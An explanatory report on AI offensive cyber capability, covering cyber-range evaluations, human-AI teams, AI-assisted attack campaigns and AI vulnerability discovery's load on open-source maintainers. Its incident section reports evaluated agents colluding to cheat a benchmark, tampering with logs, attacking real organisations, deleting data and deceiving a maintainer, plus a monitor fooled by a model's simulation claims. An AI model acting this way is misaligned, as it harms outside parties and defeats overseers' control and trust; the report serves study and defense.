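"Zero Energy" was still easier to attack than a well-defended company would be. No security staff watched for alerts, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and gaining first access was supposed to be part of the test. Zorz adds that the systems lacked the latest security updates and that the models ran without their usual safeguards.

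The simulated company was also small, had no real users and ran everything on its own premises, while most organisations use cloud services. A real network could be harder to attack, because a cloud provider may have better security than a small company, or easier, because it has careless users and forgotten old systems.

The result is also not an upper limit. AISI points out that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve performance. The NCSC treated the finding as urgent. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it describes progress in AI as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations".

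The next step is to test the models against active defenders. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response, but "Zero Energy" has only the automated protection. Its results therefore show that the models can get past stronger fixed defences, but not whether they can beat a security team that changes its defences during the attack.

### How well skill scores predict range results

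The two leading models of spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, performed about equally on both skill tests and ranges. They had nearly equal scores on AISI's expert skill tasks, and each completed the range "The Last Ones" three times in ten. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on the skill tasks in AISI's later comparison, but it would have been behind if AISI had used the 73% it gave Mythos Preview in April.

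The tests agree less well on models that anyone can download. AISI compared two of these open-weight models with earlier models from Anthropic:

| Open-weight model | Closest match on skill tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Not as far as the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Both models did worse on the range than their skill scores would predict. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from such a stall whether the model lacked a security skill or the ability to plan and work over a long period. The skill tests had a much smaller token budget than the range, but this probably doesn't explain the mismatch. When AISI raised the skill-test budget to 50 million tokens, the closest matches stayed the same. AISI treats the range comparison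 as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than skill tasks.

Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on both its short Atomic Challenges and CyScenarioBench, a set of ten attack scenarios in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures over many stages.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack skills | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
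| Evasion skills | 51% | 52% |
| Whole scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's skill scores on network attacks and exploitation look close to the maximum, but it completed only about a quarter of its scenario attempts and never solved "Zero Energy". GPT-6 Astra's skill scores were a little higher, but its scenario score was more than twice as high, and it solved "Zero Energy" in every completed run. An evaluator who saw only the skill scores in the first two rows would have known which model was better but would have badly underestimated the difference.

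Evasion, by contrast, hardly improved, so it can't explain the higher scenario score. Either the scenarios require little evasion or GPT-6 Astra found ways to succeed without it. As in CyberGym-E2E, the score for the hardest stage is probably the best predictor of overall success, but an evaluator first has to know which stage is hardest.

Once models score near the maximum on the skill tests, ranges provide most of the remaining information about how they differ. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios, so that test may also soon stop distinguishing future models.

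### When cyber tests reached real systems

Evaluators usually switch off a model's safeguards in these tests to measure its full ability. In the summer of 2026 this practice, along with weak containment, allowed models to reach real systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that this happened during security evaluations of models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, mostly by basic means. Some of these evaluations tested only single skills, so the danger isn't limited to cyber ranges.

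#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest incident began in the ExploitGym benchmark. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each in a separate test environment, communicated through an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating and also tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

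Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Six days is a short time to examine so many agents, which sent more than 70,000 messages according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

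The agents harmed an outside organisation and undermined the test itself, because a score obtained by manipulating the scoring system shows very little about whether agents can exploit the assigned flaw. OpenAI has since built a test for attacks on surrounding systems and begun to rewrite its safety framework. Axios reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

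#### Anthropic's four cases

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August. All four occurred in capture-the-flag tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

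The cases varied in severity:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model gained access to a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside systems but stopped when it realised that they were real.
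- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and concluded, in a fuller assessment, that the models had shown biased reasoning by discounting evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

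The evidence for this comes partly from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models at various points in the incidents and changed what they saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

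Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempts to hide their actions and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. This suggests that such cases are rare, but the first search had missed the fourth case, and a search can find only what its filters can detect. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

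The company has added tests for these behaviours, including a task that a model cannot solve within the permitted scope. In a recreation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. The recreation was simulated, so the results don't show what these models would do on a real network.

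Anthropic has also improved its monitoring, better isolated its test environments and set requirements for outside evaluators. Its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour in tests. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation.

#### AISI's own incident

AISI's incident happened during a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, with their safeguards off and with internet access so that they could download tools. The *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used material that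 an earlier agent had left online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

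Unlike Anthropic's models, these agents were meant to have internet access, and they didn't try to break out of their test environment. AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence on a hard task, open internet access and instructions that didn't rule out such actions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within its permitted scope. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents behaved similarly in some runs with correct instructions.

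*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers thought AISI should have expected this and faulted it for allowing open internet access soon after the Hugging Face incident. Others doubted that "rogue" was the right word for models that hacked real systems while pursuing a hacking goal. AISI agrees that its test design partly enabled the behaviour and that it was too slow to revisit its decision about internet access. But a hacking goal doesn't by itself explain the attempts to deceive an outside maintainer, which nobody had requested.

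AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also building narrower network controls for its ranges, adding monitors that can block an action during a run, and checking that each task has a solution within the rules. A model may score lower than it should if restrictions stop it from downloading the tools an attacker would use. Narrower controls could preserve access to those tools without giving a model the whole internet.

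Australia's government published similar advice in November 2026. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends limiting what agents can access, rehearsing emergency shutdowns and not relying only on instructions or a model's own safeguards. The advice on instructions is especially relevant to Anthropic's cases, in which the models were told they had no internet access but were still connected.

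## Machines, people and mixed teams compared

Even when a model completes a cyber range alone, a person might have done it better or helped the model do it better. A few researchers have studied this by entering automated systems in contests against people, or by adding people to a system that normally runs alone. Investigations of real attacks also give some idea of which tasks attackers give to AI and which they do themselves.

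### Mayhem against human teams

After winning the Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, Mayhem played against 14 human teams in the annual capture-the-flag contest at the hacking conference DEF CON. It came last with 72,047 points, close behind the 14th-placed team's 73,368. The winners, Carnegie Mellon University's Plaid Parliament of Pwning, had 113,555. Brumley reports that Mayhem was ahead of some teams for two of the three days.

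Mayhem scored 63% as many points as the winners, but that doesn't mean it was 63% as good, because a team may have been able to score many points by doing nothing. Brumley doesn't report what an idle team would have scored in this contest, but an idle machine would have come third in the tournament Mayhem had just won.

Brumley thought people were better at abstraction, intuition and creativity, and the machine at precision, brute force and scale. At one point the Carnegie Mellon team suspected a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second, because it could keep track of conditions too complicated for a person to follow. But Mayhem looked only for the kinds of flaw its builders had programmed it to find, while people could invent new kinds of attack.

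Brumley had ties to both the winner and the loser, because he heads the company that built Mayhem and was the Carnegie Mellon team's faculty mentor. He knew both sides well but had a commercial reason to present the machine as competitive.

Brumley's cost comparison is less convincing. He contrasts the $21 per working exploit in Mayhem's Linux study with the $145,000 that a hacker known as Loki won for three browser exploits at a 2016 contest. The prize doesn't measure what Loki's work cost. Loki also had to break into heavily defended browsers, while Mayhem could count whichever programs it managed to break.

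### Small jobs for non-experts

Some of the other tournament systems also took part at DEF CON, and their builders noticed that the systems did surprisingly well when people suggested inputs. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) presents a design based on this observation.

In ordinary fuzzing, a person decides what to test, a computer runs the fuzzer, and a person interprets the results. In HaCRS, the computer does all three jobs and sends a small task to a person when its methods get stuck. In each task, the person works on one program and provides one specific kind of information. The researchers built the system on Mechanical Phish, the machine that placed third in 2016, and recruited helpers for many of their experiments through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small online jobs.

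The system found 36 bugs in 85 programs on its own and 56 with help from non-experts, a gain of 55%. The helpers only produced inputs for the programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether non-experts would be as useful at triage or patching.

Having people supply inputs was a sensible place to start. Programs written for the tournament included text games, design software and web servers, and a person can usually see what such a program is for. Somebody playing a game knows what a sensible move looks like, while a fuzzer has to find one by chance. Supplying inputs is a form of preparation, much like collecting starting inputs for OSS-Fuzz. The 55% figure measures what people added to the machine, but not whether their help cost less than more computing time.

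DARPA pursued a similar idea in a programme it announced in 2018, Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS). CHESS aimed to combine automated analysis with people of varying skill, including some with no hacking experience, because expert hackers were scarce and expensive.

The AI Cyber Challenge showed that language models have since taken over much of the HaCRS helpers' work. But those models could read the source code, while HaCRS and its helpers had only the compiled programs.

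### A student contest with AI on both sides

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest on a university campus. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, 17 had never entered such a contest, and only three rated as experts. They could use a chat assistant built on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

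The researchers also ran 12 autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges, pairing each of four agent programs with each of the same three models. The strongest was a commercial security agent that had also done well in Neurogrid, a contest for AI agents only.

| Entrant | Points, out of 7,700 | Place against the human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and human hints | 5,700 | 1st |
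| The same agent without hints | 4,900 | 2nd |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 4,600 | 3rd |
| Commercial agent with Claude Opus 4.1 | 4,300 | 5th |
| Commercial agent with Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1,100 | Not in the top ten |

The best unaided agent took about four hours of running time and cost about $95 in model use. It had up to three attempts at each challenge.

The "human" teams in this comparison were often mixed teams, since many players had access to the same models as the agents. Part of the agents' advantage therefore probably came from how they used the models, because a person who only copies commands from one window to another slows the model down without adding anything. Tang and colleagues examined 2,299 chat messages to see how the players used the models. Before the contest, 80% of participants had expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but they most often pasted in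 the whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, players typically sent back the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions.

Players with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for less experienced players. Some low-scoring players repeatedly gave the assistant the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, but this worked only 13% of the time.

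Security knowledge made the most difference on the harder challenges, where players without it could spend a long time on a wrong idea. The strongest players told the assistant what they suspected or had noticed, for instance that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. They also gave it error messages and other details it couldn't see. AI experience made up for some missing security knowledge. Among players who knew little about these contests but had used AI a lot, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. These groups are small, and the players rated their own expertise.

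#### How much the hints added

The winning score of 5,700 came from a later exercise. The commercial agent's developers watched it retry the five challenges it had failed and gave it hints when it seemed stuck. It solved two more, which added 800 points. These must have been one easy challenge (300 points) and one medium one (500), so the hints didn't help it solve a hard one.

In one of the two, the agent had to recover a password from a program with a graphical window, but its test environment had no display. The agent used its whole budget trying to run the program. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it look at more of the program. This help combined expert judgement with repairs to the test environment.

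Tang and colleagues conclude that agents work best with a person who steps in occasionally. That is plausible, but this exercise is weak evidence for it. The people giving the hints had built the agent and knew which challenges it had failed. The exercise also had no comparison in which the agent got another attempt and a larger budget but no hints.

The contest also provides little evidence about experts or current models. Its human players were mostly students, a much weaker field than the one Mayhem faced, and AISI's time-horizon estimates put Sonnet 4.5 well behind later models.

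### Who did what in reported attacks

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People made the main decisions:

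- which organisations to attack;
- whether to go from examining a target to breaking in;
- whether to use stolen credentials to get further into a network;
- which data to take and keep.

The report gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude worked on a stolen database for two to six hours, and a person took five to 20 minutes to decide what to keep. If we pair the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other, people accounted for 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples. Anthropic puts the human share of the total effort at 10% to 20%, so the estimate depends a good deal on what one counts.

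#### Doubts about the percentages

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes the scepticism about Anthropic's estimate. The article quotes a shorter announcement in which Anthropic credits AI with 80% to 90% of "the campaign". That is a larger claim than 80% to 90% of the tactical work, because a campaign also includes planning, building the tools and using what was stolen.

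Even the narrower figure is best treated as rough. Anthropic based it on the pace and number of requests and on patterns of activity, and could see only what happened in Claude. If the attackers spent weeks building their framework, or checked the results elsewhere, Claude's records wouldn't show it. They must have done some checking, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

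The share of actions people take can also make them look nearly irrelevant when they aren't. The security company CrowdStrike measured an agent in a later campaign at more than 1,500 commands an hour, about 37 times human speed, according to bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). That implies a person enters about 40 an hour. Someone working at that rate alongside the agent would enter fewer than 3% of the commands, even if the attack would have failed without them.

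Anthropic later concluded that the 2025 campaign used an unremarkable number of techniques but stood out for how the attackers used an agent to connect the stages. The framework that people built therefore explains much of what the AI could do.

#### The campaigns of autumn 2026

More recent reports describe similar divisions of labour, with one partial exception.

| Operation | What people did | What the AI did |
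|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Chose targets, approved the main steps | 80% to 90% of the tactical work |
| Espionage with the ARTEX framework, October 2026 | Chose targets, supplied stolen keys, gave instructions at decision points | Chose and sent the commands |
| Attacks on educational institutions, reported November 2026 | Chose targets, made the first break-in by hand | Explored the network and took over administrator accounts |
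| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Set up the system | Found flaws, wrote exploits and ran them |

*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) covers the middle two. The group using ARTEX attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside nine of them. Against a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent authentication keys from a 2022 data export and another key from a 2024 leak. The agent did the rest of the work, but it might have failed without keys that somebody had collected years earlier.

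In the attacks on educational institutions, people broke in, spent about a day looking around and then waited two weeks. Once they had installed the agent, it took three or four days to reach the accounts that control the network.

In September 2026, Google's threat analysts said they had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. The cases they had seen still began with a person's instructions, although CyberInsider reports that one criminal used a group of agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that attackers had crossed "a significant threshold".

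The new evidence was a system Google named exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system watches for security patches to widely used software, infers what each one fixes, then writes an exploit and runs it. Google's analysts believe no person was involved at any stage of the intrusion.

People had still set the system up and given it access to language models. They may also have chosen what kind of victim to look for, since the stolen data came mainly from French media, entertainment and education websites. The search was easier than looking for zero-days, because a patch shows where the flaw was, much as the code changes did in the AI Cyber Challenge.

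Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google's analysts found exploit_agent on an exposed server that also held victims' data. The files are good evidence of how the system was meant to run, but weaker evidence that nobody intervened during a particular attack. The system also left conspicuous traces that make it easier to detect, which fits the low evasion scores in Irregular's tests.

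Unattended systems can also produce a lot of useless work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

By November 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving agent frameworks. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes these frameworks as automating stages of an attack. In CISA's view, they let attackers work faster and reach more targets, but with the same techniques as before.

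### Where human help has moved

People now contribute less to individual stages of the work. In 2017 a system found many more bugs when non-experts wrote inputs for it, but models can now write inputs themselves. In the student contest, even a short exchange with a person often took time without helping the model, unless the person had information the model lacked.

The sizes of the gains can't show how fast this is happening. HaCRS found 55% more bugs with help, and the agent in the student contest solved 17% more challenges, 14 instead of 12. But the agent had failed only five challenges on its own, and with hints it solved two of them, or 40%.

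Most of the remaining human work comes before the run, at a few decision points during it, and afterwards. People build the framework, choose the targets, supply information that the agent can't get, and check the results. Much of this takes little time during an attack, which lets one operator handle many targets. It may also require less skill than it used to. Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next year. The student contest gives this some support, since players with little security knowledge could do well if they knew how to use AI.

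It is less clear how many of these decisions still need a person. A spy agency may want to approve a break-in for political reasons, even if the agent could have proceeded correctly without approval. OpenAI's Astra models completed AISI's hardest range with no approvals, which suggests that many of the pauses for approval in real campaigns are optional. There can be good reasons to keep them, since unattended agents broke into real companies during some evaluations. A person or a program still has to check the agent's results, because an agent may report a worthless password that it invented.

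## AI vulnerability discovery in use, and the work left to maintainers

Since 2024, defenders have used language models to search real software for flaws, and people have had to decide which reported flaws are real and fix them. Published counts suggest that finding flaws has sped up far more than fixing them, at least in projects that rely on volunteers.

### Google's Big Sleep

Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind built Big Sleep, which found its first real flaw, an error in SQLite, in October 2024. Project Zero reports that the developers fixed the error before it appeared in an official release, so it never affected SQLite's users.

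In July 2025 Big Sleep found a more urgent flaw in SQLite. Techzine reports that Google's threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, which the analysts could not identify until Big Sleep found it. Google Cloud presents this as probably the first time an AI agent directly stopped attackers from using a real vulnerability. The analysts' intelligence helped the agent choose its target.

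In August 2025, Google published its first list of vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep, 20 flaws in open-source software. According to Particle.news' *Google Publishes First 20 Vulnerabilities Found by Big Sleep AI*, the agent found and reproduced the flaws by itself, and human experts then checked the reports. Google withheld the details until patches were ready, so at least some of the flaws were presumably still unpatched when the list came out.

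Experts can check twenty reports one by one, but these went to projects that already had a backlog. In FFmpeg's *fuzzer and security issues* (2025), a maintainer of the video tool counted 17 open security flaws from OSS-Fuzz and wrote that new issues seemed to be arriving faster. Big Sleep's reports added to these. The maintainer cited the steady stream of security issues as one reason the project's next major release was late.

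### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's search is much larger. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. A month later, Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

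Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla's figure is the most informative because it counts repaired flaws. Anthropic gives no total for the flaws its partners have fixed.

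The open-source scan is better documented. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the May counts of reports and fixes, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated its public dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
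| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Six outside security firms do most of the reviewing. They reproduce each flaw, assess its severity and write a report for the maintainers. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) to maintainers without this review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The 94% therefore applies only to the reviewed findings, and the other reports may contain a larger share of errors.

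A finding can also be real without being useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94% includes duplicates and bugs maintainers are unlikely to fix. In November Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after discovering that many duplicated its other findings, so some maintainers had received the same bug from Anthropic more than once.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes: most reports were still within the customary 90 days, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. The first reason now explains much less, because the 90 days for every report sent by 22 May had run out by 20 August. Even if all 629 fixes were for those 1,596 early reports, 61% of the reports still had no known fix in November. The share of real flaws left unfixed is probably somewhat lower, because some early reports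 must have been duplicates or mistakes.

Outsiders have struggled to reconcile the numbers. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" about how few flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic had not released the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's ledger of findings about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

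Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. The article takes the fact that the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones as a reason to doubt the rate of real findings. This argument goes too far, because a withdrawn entry may describe a real bug. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known, or when an edit moves the finding to a new entry.

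Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more troubling. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two classes and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, Anthropic's own reviewers confirmed only 62% as high or critical. Maintainers with too many reports need to know which to read first, and severity ratings are little help with that when nearly every report is rated in the top classes.

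### Epoch AI's review

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assessed the two claims separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

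The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Either a much better model or a much larger search would produce roughly this increase. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Running an older model on the same code with the same budget would distinguish between the two explanations.

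The best counterexample is curl, one of the most heavily audited open-source projects, which other AI tools had already examined. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in it. The maintainers confirmed one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But one well-searched project can't show how the model does on neglected code, where most of the remaining vulnerabilities probably are.

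Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably came from making fewer false reports and judging severity better. The claim about false reports is plausible, since a model that can write a working exploit can also check that a flaw is real. The later ledger data cast some doubt on the claim about severity, because Mythos Preview's ratings were far above the maintainers', though it may still judge severity better than earlier models did.

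### After the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA paid the finalists of its contest to continue their work on real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency set aside $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important projects, with up to $200,000 per team and $10,000 per project. DARPA reviewed each proposal and monitored how the teams dealt with maintainers. By the end of the programme in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis.

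DARPA awarded $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw, excluding computing and development costs. This is a more complete price than the contest's $152 per success because the teams had to convince a maintainer as well as pass automated scoring. Cybersecurity Dive does not report how many of these flaws were fixed.

The teams had to change their systems to produce reports that maintainers could read, because the contest software had accepted structured data. Trail of Bits links proposed fixes to the issues on its public list, so a maintainer can start from a draft fix.

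Organisations that run critical infrastructure have been slower to accept help. Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some thought their own staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success, and its partnership with the US health department has led to many fixes in medical devices.

All seven finalist systems were free to download, but few people could use them. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined the code more than half a year after the contest and concluded that the systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams". They identified three barriers:

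- Each team had built its own versions of the same basic services, such as tracking what the models cost, and had to maintain them alone.
- The systems depended on the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed. Atlantis, the winner, needed more than 20 virtual machines there.
- No system let outsiders take out one part, such as the patching agent, and use it elsewhere.

"Largely unusable" is slightly harsh, because four of the teams had released a version or a guide for running their system locally. But none of the four solved the third problem.

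Chin and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the winning team, built a common platform that accepts any project prepared for OSS-Fuzz. They moved Atlantis onto it and found ten new bugs, three of them high severity, in eight projects. This small trial tested only one system, but it shows that the techniques work away from the contest's machines. The platform could also help with measurement, because researchers could remove or swap one component at a time, an experiment that the study of the final had to leave out.

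### What reaches the maintainers

AI has both helped and burdened the curl project. Chin and colleagues report that curl ended its bug bounty after machine-written submissions overwhelmed reviewers with unconfirmed findings. Its maintainers have also used AI code scanners. A bounty encourages people to send doubtful reports because they might be paid, and the project has to check them. A project that runs a scanner itself can choose when to run it and how many results to examine.

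Accurate reports can cause resentment too. FFmpeg's maintainers criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without supplying patches and called the reports "CVE slop". Anthropic writes that several maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

The Linux kernel's developers already had a growing backlog of syzbot reports, and Project Glasswing and the DARPA finalists have since added their own findings. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome had received more bug reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025. Even with paid staff, the Chrome team had to adapt, and Google changed its reward programme to favour flaws that its own tools would miss.

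Chrome now automates much of its bug report triage. Software removes spam and duplicates, reproduces the bug, adds a severity rating and sends the report to the right developer. Developers can still change a rating they disagree with. Google estimates that this automation saves hundreds of hours a month.

Volunteer projects mostly depend on outside help. Google and others gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source maintainers, and Anthropic has partnered with it. Google is also a founding member of Akrites, which aims to collect vulnerability reports in one place so that each maintainer has fewer to sort. A shared clearinghouse could catch duplicates from different finders, which no single company can do. The credits behind Project Glasswing are worth up to eight times the Alpha-Omega donation. Partners can also spend those credits on writing fixes, but maintainers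 mostly lack human labor.

### A simple queue

Anthropic's two sets of figures are 164 days apart, or 23.4 weeks. In that time its total of reports rose by 3,491 and the known fixes by 532:

- reports: 3,491 / 23.4 ≈ 149 a week
- fixes: 532 / 23.4 ≈ 23 a week
- growth in unfixed reports: 149 − 23 ≈ 126 a week

At 23 fixes a week, the 4,458 open reports would take almost four years to clear even if no more arrived. This shows how slow the current rate is, but it isn't a forecast, because some reports will turn out to be invalid and Anthropic misses some fixes. The rate shows little sign of improving. Based on the 421 fixes listed on the dashboard in late August, the rate was about 24 a week before then and 21 a week afterwards.

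These totals cover 680 projects, an average of seven or eight reports each. Few projects would struggle to handle Anthropic's reports alone. The load becomes serious when reports concentrate on a popular project, or when several finders search it at once.

Consider a project whose maintainer can spend five hours a week on reports. Google puts triage by hand at 5 to 30 minutes or more per report, so at 30 minutes each the maintainer can review ten a week. If eight arrive, the maintainer keeps up. Suppose that better tools double this to 16 and nothing else changes. The backlog after t weeks is

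(16 − 10) × t

and a new report waits for backlog / 10 weeks, if the maintainer takes reports in order.

| Weeks since the increase | Reports waiting | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 2.4 weeks |
| 13 | 78 | 8 weeks |
| 26 | 156 | 16 weeks |
| 52 | 312 | 31 weeks |

The arrival and review rates are invented, but the queue will keep growing for as long as reports arrive faster than maintainers can review them. At these rates, after about 21 weeks, a new report waits more than 90 days for review. A finder who follows the usual 90-day disclosure deadline could then publish the flaw before anyone at the project has read the report.

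Accuracy matters as much as volume. If 94% of reports describe real flaws, maintainers who review ten a week will find about nine, but they will find only two if one in five does, as with the five findings in curl. Reviewing the most serious reports first protects users better than reviewing them in the order they arrive, provided the severity labels are reasonably reliable.

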